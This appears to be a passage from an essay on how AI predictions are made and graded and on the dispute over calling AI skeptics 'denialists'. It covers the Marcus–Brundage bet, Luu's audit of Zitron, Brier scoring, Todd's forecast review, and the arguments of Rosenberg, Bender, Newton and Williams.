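8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays.
9. Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries.
10. Turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human help. If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

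At those odds, Brundage's side appeals only to someone who thinks AI has at least a 91% chance of succeeding, and Marcus's side appeals to anyone who thinks the chance is lower. As both men point out, readers therefore can't tell from the terms how skeptical Marcus is. The terms are also weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence than they might seem, because both men pledged to donate their money whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

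Marcus and Brundage describe four of the tasks as pushing the limits of the most proficient humans. To complete eight tasks, AI has to do at least two of those four. One commenter thought the book, screenplay and science tasks went beyond general intelligence and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal.

A panel that both men accept will decide, with broad discretion, which it will need because people disagree every year about which books deserve a Pulitzer. The mathematics task was also too loosely defined at first. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, he and Ernest Davis, who had devised the task, narrowed it to proofs that rely on results already in computer-readable libraries. They made this change openly and long before the deadline, so it doesn't count as shifting criteria. A system must convert all 20 papers to pass, so one with a 95% chance of success on each paper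 would pass only 36% of the time.

In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (September 2026), Marcus put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero". He gave no task-by-task results, and he is a party to the bet. Two results since then make zero harder to defend. Models have mastered the small, instruction-free games of ARC-AGI-3, which bears on task 4, and Claude formalized a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, which bears on task 10. Neither result fulfills the task as written, because ARC-AGI-3 covers far less than "almost any new video game" and Claude formalized a proof it had helped to create, not papers picked by a judge.

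Forecasters favored Marcus early on. In Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people gave him an 83% chance of winning. But on related questions, forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI would read novels reliably by 2030 and a 90% chance that it would convert arbitrary proofs. Their doubt was mostly about whether AI would do eight of the tasks within three years.

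### Elon Musk's moving dates

In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human "probably around the end of next year", meaning 2025. On August 31, 2026, he wrote that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus called this the same prediction with the date quietly pushed back.

The prediction's wording also changed. Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* notes that the new version excludes physical work. The new version also covers every digital task, whereas the old one depended on what "smarter" means. *2025 in AI predictions*, a forum review, graded the 2024 prediction "mostly false" but added that it is hard to evaluate because AI's abilities are uneven.

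A bet would have forced Musk to define his terms. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) made an early offer in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Marcus offered $1 million in 2024, and wrote in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that an investor had proposed raising it to $10 million. He repeated the $1 million offer in 2026 and says Musk didn't answer either time. Musk's silence is weak evidence about what he believes, since even $10 million is trivial to him. Alexander also turned down a bet with Marcus, for a good reason.

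Prediction markets let people bet on Musk's claims without his taking part. Tangermann's *Elon Musk Haters Have Found a Hilariously Easy Way to Make Money* describes a man who made more than $36,000 this way, partly by betting that Tesla would not release an "unsupervised" version of its driving software by the end of 2025. In another market, Musk called a bet on a Tesla robotaxi service by July 2025 a "money-making opportunity", and the odds tripled to about 40%. Only a service open to the general public counted, and Tesla did not have one in time. These bets are good evidence that the dates Musk predicts are too early, but not that other people's predictions are.

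### Dan Luu's audit of Ed Zitron

Most people who make predictions about AI never bet on them, so someone has to grade what they wrote. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), Luu did this for Zitron, the most widely cited AI skeptic Luu had come across. Zitron runs a public relations firm and writes a newsletter that had more than 80,000 subscribers when *Wired* profiled him.

Luu, a programmer, got the idea from a Reddit list of Zitron's failed predictions. The list had appeared in a forum for AI enthusiasts, so it could have been cherry-picked. Luu instead asked ChatGPT to list predictions without favoring right or wrong ones, read or skimmed the posts it linked to, and dropped predictions that ChatGPT had misread. Luu also removed predictions that nobody could test and those that were nearly certain to come true, such as Zitron's claim that OpenAI would either collapse or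 raise a lot more money. The Reddit list had wrongly counted that claim as a failure.

Luu found that Zitron had been wrong about almost everything that could be checked. Tsai (2026), in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions*, quotes two of the items below:

| Zitron's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Meta is "kind of a dying company" (November 2024) | Revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026 |
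| 500 million users for Google's Gemini by the end of the year is absurd | Gemini reached 750 million |
| The coding tool Cursor could not plausibly sell for $10 billion | It sold for $60 billion |
| The AI bubble will pop by mid-2026 at the latest | It did not |

Luu also looked at Zitron's reasons. As evidence of Meta's decline, Zitron selectively cited an outside estimate that Facebook was losing users, when most estimates and Meta's own figures showed the opposite.

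The audit has weaknesses. Luu plainly despised the material, graded it alone and expected the post to contain errors. Luu corrected one after a reader pointed out that a prediction graded as being about GPT-5 was about GPT-4.5. Luu thought a good audit would need either one grader with very unusual endurance or a team grading independently. These weaknesses matter less where a grade rests on company revenues or sale prices, which are the same whoever looks them up.

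Most items in the table concern business, which is also where Zitron makes his best points. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* credits him with noticing in 2024 that companies were reporting no effect from AI on their business. A reader whom Tsai quotes still agrees with Zitron that OpenAI and Anthropic may never earn enough to cover their spending commitments. That question is open, but Zitron was wrong when he claimed in 2024 that generative AI was "peaking, if it hasn't already peaked."

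According to Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*, Vanity Fair asked Zitron about his wrong predictions since 2024. He said he had learned a lot in those two years, including that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time". Luu found that Zitron made fewer dated predictions after that and more that nobody could check. In IT Brew's 2026 interview, *Ed Zitron on AI bubbles, government subsidies, and more*, he said models could do basically the same things as a year earlier, though they might be better at coding.

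### How to score a forecast

Grading predictions as right or wrong ignores how sure the forecaster was. A 2022 tournament asked for probabilities instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 participants, a mix of subject experts and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions.

In one forecast, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top contest for school students, by 2025. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025.

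The Brier score measures how bad such a miss is. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the score is

B = (p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The superforecasters' 2.3% scored (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95. Enthusiasts can do almost as badly. The 90% that Metaculus forecasters gave to an image model winning Alexander's bet in 2023 scored 0.81.

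The score rewards people for saying what they really think. A forecaster who believes something is 70% likely can expect to score 0.21 by saying 70%, but a worse 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

One terrible score is weak evidence that someone forecasts badly, however. If a forecaster's probabilities are accurate, about one in 43 events given a 2.3% chance will happen. It also has little effect on a long record. The Institute scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. If someone averaged 0.10 on the other 37, the Olympiad question would raise their average only to 0.12. Over all 38, superforecasters and experts did about equally well.

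The Brier score also penalizes extreme overconfidence too lightly. Luu thought the wording of some of Zitron's failed predictions implied a probability of at least 99.9999%. A miss at that level scores almost 1.00, barely worse than the superforecasters' 0.95, although the outcome should have surprised the near-certain forecaster far more. A logarithmic score, which takes the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them better, giving the superforecasters 3.8 and the near-certain forecaster 13.8.

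### Benjamin Todd's scores

In March 2025 Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and readers accused him of believing company hype. In October 2026 he compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened and found that his own had mostly been too slow (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
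|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

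Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. OpenAI published its model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.

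Todd mentions only that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics, and that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd did not score critics as a group. Marcus did better when he predicted that no single system would solve more than four of his own ten tasks by the end of 2025. By his count, none came close.

"Almost everyone" is too strong for forecasts over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also close on most other benchmarks, though it was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. These forecasters expected a higher FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 than Todd expected for the end of 2026.

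### Why good records can mislead

AI progressed unusually fast during the 18 months Todd reviewed, so forecasters who had expected rapid progress were bound to look accurate. A review starting in 1957 would include Herbert Simon's prediction of a computer chess champion, which came true 30 years late. One starting in 2016 would include Geoffrey Hinton's failed prediction that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. Todd also relied mostly on benchmarks and revenue. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now.

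Luu also worried that the choice of questions could distort scores. Suppose someone makes ten bold predictions at 99% confidence and all ten fail. Their average Brier score is 0.98. If they add 90 truisms at 99.9%, the average falls to about 0.10, which looks excellent. Luu therefore left out the claim that OpenAI would either collapse or raise money. But the grader has to judge which predictions are too easy to count, and a biased grader could do this unfairly.

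Precisely worded criteria can also fail to measure what a bet is about. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) chose criteria that anyone can look up, such as whether Anthropic's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million. But according to Todd, Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year by September 2026. Investors could lose most of their money while its revenue stayed far above $400 million. The two bettors acknowledged that a crash is hard to define.

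Many forecasts also depend on the same few facts. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. The faster trend continued and raised scores in both mathematics and programming, so his misses on those two benchmarks were largely one mistake. Someone who guessed right about the trend would have got several forecasts right because of that one guess.

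Overconfidence is common on every side. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked readers for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On a question about competitive programming, the ranges were so narrow and far apart that no result could fall within more than half of them.

Some critics reject forecasting AI at all. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer offered a three-year bet while insisting that people should judge AI only by what it can do now. That is a sensible way to judge claims about today's models, but someone deciding whether to start a four-year computer science degree needs some view of what AI will be able to do by the end of it.

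Skill at forecasting one subject doesn't necessarily carry over to another. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, but in Todd's comparison they were among the worst at predicting AI. Similarly, forecasters who have done well on AI so far may not do as well on its later stages. Todd estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the "AI 2027" scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he checked. But its most alarming predictions are about what happens once AI overtakes people, and benchmark scores and revenue from 2026 are weak evidence about that.

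## The dispute over the word denial

Checking a skeptic's predictions one by one, as Luu did with Ed Zitron's, takes a lot of work. In late 2025 the computer scientist Louis Rosenberg instead said that people who doubted AI progress were in denial.

### Doubt explained as grief

Rosenberg runs the company Unanimous AI and has warned about superintelligence for more than a decade. Big Think published his essay *The rise of AI denialism*, and VentureBeat ran another version. He complained that since the mixed reviews of GPT-5, pundits and influencers had declared that progress was slowing, that scaling had "hit the wall", that AI was a bubble and that its output was "slop". In his view, the public believed them out of denial, the first stage of grief, because people may soon lose their "cognitive supremacy".

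He was right that progress had not slowed, as METR's time horizons show. But whether AI is a bubble depends on prices, and investors can overpay for a technology that works, as they did with British railways before railway shares collapsed in the 1840s.

As evidence against a bubble, Rosenberg cited a Deloitte survey in which 85% of organizations increased their AI investment in 2025 and 91% planned to do so in 2026. Investment also rises during bubbles, so this hardly favors either view. He added McKinsey's finding that 20% of organizations already got tangible value from generative AI, which a critic could cite as evidence that most did not. He left out the critics' best experimental evidence at the time, a METR trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers down.

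He also asked where these experts had been when people were auctioning cartoon NFTs (digital collectibles) for millions. Some of them had been objecting, including David Gerard, who published a book attacking cryptocurrency in 2017 and now co-writes the anti-AI site Pivot to AI.

Rosenberg quoted none of the pundits, so readers can't tell whether anyone held all of these views or why. He did address one real argument, that true creativity requires inner motivation. His reply, that this defines creativity by how people experience it and ignores the quality of the work, is fair. But he gave no evidence that the doubters were grieving. His diagnosis is itself an unsupported alternative explanation, though of the critics rather than the machine. Someone who had tried GPT-5 and found it disappointing would have said much the same things.

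He could have found people to quote. In Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, for instance, a skeptic argues that the improvements people perceive in AI are often design tricks that make them trust it more. METR's tasks can test that claim, because a computer scores them and a chatbot's pleasant manner doesn't affect whether its code runs.

Rosenberg is not simply an AI enthusiast either. According to Voices of VR's *Socratic Dialogue on the Future of AI and XR* (2026), he took the side against AI in a debate at a technology conference.

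### Refusing a premise or denying a fact

The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, replied in January with *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (2026). She called Rosenberg's essay lazy for arguing with unnamed "pundits", "influencers" and "voices". Her main objection was that opponents of AI are refusing to accept premises, which is different from denying a fact. The premises she listed were that AI is a single thing, is inevitable, has promise and will bring unlimited productivity.

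Her distinction works well for the claim that AI's spread is inevitable. A union can accept that a chatbot is able to answer the phone and still bargain to keep chatbots out of a call center. Rosenberg wrote that denial would not stop AI from entering every part of life. Laws and contracts, however, might keep it out of some parts.

It works less well for claims about what AI can do. Bender's book with Alex Hanna is called *The AI Con*, and calling a product a con is a factual claim that it doesn't do what the seller promises. Anyone who makes that claim has to look at test results, whoever ran the tests.

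Bender was also answering Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, who had said on a podcast that critics who dismiss AI as a scam drop out of the discussion about limiting its harms. He wanted more critics to give AI the hardest tests they could. Bender wrote, "No, thank you," because she did not see it as her job to test products for the companies that sell them. She is entitled to focus on labor and data regulation instead, but then other people will supply the evidence about what the models can do.

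Unlike Rosenberg, Bender quoted the people she disagreed with and gave timestamps for Mollick's remarks. But she chose to take on an essay she called "very silly" rather than the strongest case for rapid progress. In October 2026, Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reported her complaint about news coverage that accepts what AI insiders say while ignoring critics or putting them in the "sceptics box".

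The lawyer Richard Stevens raised a different objection in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*. Rosenberg's title accused people of denialism, which means rejecting established facts despite overwhelming proof, but his text described denial, an ordinary reaction to bad news. Stevens called this poisoning the well, because readers who believe the accusation have no reason to listen to the arguments of the people accused.

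Stevens suggested that real denialism about AI would mean claiming that AI doesn't exist, that nobody uses language models, or that AI systems never improve. Somewhat less extreme claims can also fairly be called denial. The writer who kept insisting that the Riemann proof failed after Lean's experts had confirmed it was rejecting an established fact, even if she believed that AI improves in other ways. But the word is a poor fit for doubts about where AI is heading, because nothing about that is established.

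Mind Matters belongs to the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, and the site asks readers to support its work "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". Rosenberg could cite that as the motive he had in mind, but "denialism" and "denial" would still mean different things.

The word had been used about AI some years earlier. Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Denialism* (2021) surveyed people who doubt that AI is dangerous, compared them with other skeptics of science and proposed ways to reduce their doubts, "at least amongst artificial intelligence researchers". Public health writers use "denialism" for people who reject what nearly all the experts accept, whereas Yampolskiy applied it to the experts themselves.

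### Casey Newton's two camps

Critics had already argued over a similar label in December 2024. In Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, the journalist Casey Newton divided them into two camps after attending an AI conference in Berkeley. He wrote that people who worked on AI mostly thought it was "real and dangerous", while outside critics thought it was "fake and sucks".

Newton wrote that the outsiders believe language models can't become superintelligent, that making them bigger is bringing diminishing returns, that these limits are permanent, and that the companies will therefore probably never earn back their investment. The only outside critic he named was Gary Marcus, whom he associated with the conclusion that language models would soon go the way of NFTs. But later in the piece he reported that Marcus expects powerful AI to arrive eventually, and conceded that Marcus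 "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly".

Marcus replied that he has always expected AGI, just not soon, and that he sees language models as one useful tool among many. He also rejected the idea that AI must be either fake or dangerous, arguing that a model with no grasp of facts can still produce propaganda and that one that makes things up would be dangerous in a weapon.

In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, David Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, uses the example of ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that is supposed to tell police where someone has fired a gun. Early on, journalists asked whether such surveillance threatened privacy, which assumes that it works. An audit in New York later found that it wasted officers' time. By Karpf's account, police forces spent millions on a tool that made too many errors, and they harassed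 innocent people because they trusted it.

The educator Benjamin Riley (2024) tried to improve on the division into two camps. His *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* describes eight groups, including cognitive scientists, teachers, artists and people who study technology and power, and puts Marcus in a category of his own. Riley asked whether the members of each group think AI is fake or that it sucks, and answered no for seven and "kind of" for one, the "neo-Luddites", where he placed Zitron and Pivot to AI. Those were also the only names Newton gave when Riley pressed him for skeptics other than Marcus. The camp Newton described therefore did exist, but it was a small part of AI skepticism.

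Willison (2024), a programmer whom Riley put among the "technical" skeptics, thought the description of that group sounded right. But Riley is a self-described skeptic and a friend of Marcus, and his list has problems too. He wrote that Bender and her colleagues "absolutely do not believe that AI is fake". A year later, Bender argued that undercutting the idea of AI as a single thing was a necessary step in countering the hype. She thinks the harm is real but the category isn't, so there is no simple yes-or-no answer to whether she believes AI is fake.

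Newton had a point about the critics' record. Karpf granted that, from a certain vantage point, skeptics had kept saying AI could handle text but not images, then images but not video, without admitting how fast it was improving. Someone who had said all of this would be shifting criteria, but Karpf didn't quote anyone who had.

In 2022 the writer Erik Hoel accused Gary Marcus of shifting goalposts and called him "representative of AI critics everywhere". Marcus answered that Hoel had not pointed to a single goalpost that had moved. The old standard Hoel quoted came from a 2012 article, in which Marcus wrote that deep learning was a long way from using knowledge of what objects are for. Ten years later Marcus was making the same complaint about image generators, which seemed to lack knowledge of what wheels are for, so he had not changed his test, even if he was wrong about deep learning.

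Marcus generalized just as freely about the other side when he wrote, in his second reply to Newton, that optimists never say they are sorry when their predictions fail. But Scott Alexander had already withdrawn his claim to have won the bet on AI pictures and agreed to wait. To his credit, Marcus admitted in the same reply that computers had mastered Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, sooner than he had imagined.

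Karpf thought the real question was whose failed predictions deserve more patience, and he favored giving less to people with more money and power behind them. That is a sensible way for journalists to decide whom to check first, but it doesn't help anyone work out who is right.

### What research on motive can show

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin's experiment on the AI effect is the research that bears most closely on Rosenberg's idea that people feel threatened. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they set it up. They chose ten traits that people share with AI, such as using logic, language and memory, and ten that seem distinctively human, such as humor and spirituality. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. Respondents rated humans above AI on all 20 traits, but the gap was small for the shared ones and large for the others.

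In the main test, people who had read about AI rated the distinctive traits as more essential to being human than people who had read about trees did. In another experiment, people who were merely told that AI was improving did the same. The full series had five studies and 5,111 participants.

But Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people would play down logic, language and the other shared traits, and this didn't happen. The participants kept the old standards and only put more weight on other traits, so they did not shift criteria. Santoro and Monin collected their data in the months before ChatGPT made language models famous, and they ask whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened.

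Studies of art come closer to the pattern. In *Moving the Goal Posts*, some people rated an AI-made sculpture before a human-made one. Compared with people who saw only the human work, they judged it more by criteria that apply less to AI. In *Defending humankind* (2023), people liked the same artwork less when it was labeled as AI-made, especially if they believed that only humans can be creative.

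*Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) tested how authorship labels affect the judgments of both people and AI models. In the study, 556 people compared passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial incident in many styles, with GPT-4's versions. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels and some saw false ones. People showed a bias of 13.7 percentage points toward human authorship, a fairly small effect (Cohen's h = 0.28). Thirteen AI models did the same task and showed a bias of 34.3 points (h = 0.70).

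A language model presumably has no wounded human pride. It may have learned the preference from human writing, so pride could still cause it in people. But the result shows that a judge can mark down AI's work without grieving over it, which weakens Rosenberg's explanation.

These findings describe averages, so they could not refute a particular critic. If a label changes roughly 14 judgments in 100, we still don't know whether a given reviewer's judgment is among the 14. People can also have bad motives for believing something true. Even if Thomas Bloom had disliked OpenAI, the old papers with the solutions to those ten Erdős problems would still have existed. Commercial motives, including Rosenberg's own as the head of an AI company, don't make a claim false either.

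Both sides can also explain their opponents' views by motive. The philosopher Joshua May argues in *Why Smart People Make Weak Arguments* that intellectuals condemn AI because it threatens their status, and calls this "classic motivated reasoning". Cal Newport argues in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* that people who had spent years worrying about rogue AI seized on ChatGPT as proof that they had been right, and came to see themselves as potential saviors of humanity. Both explanations may be true of some people. But if they were enough to refute a view, they would refute both the skeptics and the believers without any evidence about AI.

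### Does naming a tactic help?

There is evidence from other fields that pointing out a bad argument can work. *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (Schmid and Betsch, 2019) reports six experiments on how to limit a denier's influence on an audience. Participants heard or read a kind of radio show in which someone spoke against vaccines or, in one experiment, against climate science, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *News & Views*.

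The researchers compared two kinds of reply. If a denier objects that vaccines are not completely safe, a topic rebuttal would use the facts, in this case that vaccines have an excellent safety record. A technique rebuttal, in an example from Pocket, would be that no medicine is 100% safe, so the denier is demanding the impossible.

When nobody answered the denier, people became less favorable to vaccination and less inclined to get vaccinated. Either kind of rebuttal reduced this effect. Using both worked no better than using one, and the researchers found no sign that rebuttals backfired. According to Scientific American, the benefit was greatest among people already prone to antiscience beliefs. Brewminate's *Talking to Science Deniers Is Not Entirely Hopeless* notes that the experiments did not test in-person conversations or hard-core deniers.

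Schmid and Betsch knew in advance which side was right and counted it as success when the audience moved toward that side. In arguments about AI, often nobody knows yet which side is right. A technique rebuttal might do harm by persuading an audience just as well when the critic is correct.

A critic might say that a hospital shouldn't use a language model to set drug doses because it still makes mistakes. This strict standard is reasonable, because dosing errors can kill patients even at a rate that would hardly matter in holiday itineraries. An enthusiast could still reply that the critic is demanding perfection, and the audience might well agree, but the useful answer is a topic rebuttal that compares the model's error rate on doses with that of doctors and pharmacists.

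Naming a technique is still worthwhile when it tells people what is missing. Someone told "You haven't said which model failed" can answer in a sentence and improve the evidence, whereas any argument against "You are in denial" sounds like more denial.

Politeness matters less than one might think. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander calls Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" and jokes that he proposed a debate only because California law forbids challenging people to duels. Rosenberg wrote nothing nearly as rude. But Alexander names his opponent, quotes him and addresses his four arguments in order. Readers can therefore look up what Pinker said and judge the criticism, and some will conclude that Alexander was too harsh.

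### Doubt about speed and scale

Dan Williams, who writes about the psychology of belief, set out a form of doubt that is much harder to call denial. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), published two days after the announcement of the Riemann proof, begins with the view he doubts, which is that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable people, and that the world will change radically very shortly afterward.

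Williams then gives the evidence in its favor, including METR's time horizons, the summer's results in mathematics and the good record of a five-year scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of "AI 2027", wrote in 2021. He does not cite selectively, and a reader who stopped there would think he was a believer.

Responsible skepticism, as Williams uses the term, means accepting that AI is improving rapidly. It rules out dismissing models as fancy autocomplete, saying that they can't do things they already do, confidently predicting that deep learning is about to hit a wall, and assuming that human abilities depend on something mysterious that no machine could reproduce. The remaining dispute is about speed and scale. AI may speed up its own development more slowly than the believers expect, superintelligence may be more uneven and less powerful, and society may take longer to change.

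Williams grants what models have already done, so new results of the same kind don't force him to change his criteria. But a skeptic could still use "slower than you think" as an excuse after every advance, so the claim needs a date or a rate. For example, a skeptic could predict that models' time horizon will take longer to double in 2027 than in 2026, which METR's figures could then disprove.

Williams counts Pinker among the responsible skeptics, weeks after Alexander accused Pinker of dishonorable writing. The better description depends partly on which of Pinker's arguments one considers. In 2023 he doubted that models would quickly get better at simple reasoning about time, a claim that would fail Williams's test because they soon did. His later argument that even a very intelligent system has to wait for the results of experiments passes easily, since it concerns speed.

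One general reason Williams gives for doubt is that extraordinary things rarely happen, so people should start out thinking them unlikely. That is reasonable, but evidence must be able to change the estimate. Someone who first gave the believers' view a 2% chance, then saw evidence ten times as likely if the view is true as if it is false, should raise the estimate to about 17% and would still be a skeptic. Williams says that skeptics have no conclusive argument and must accept that the believers may be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in what societies decide to do.
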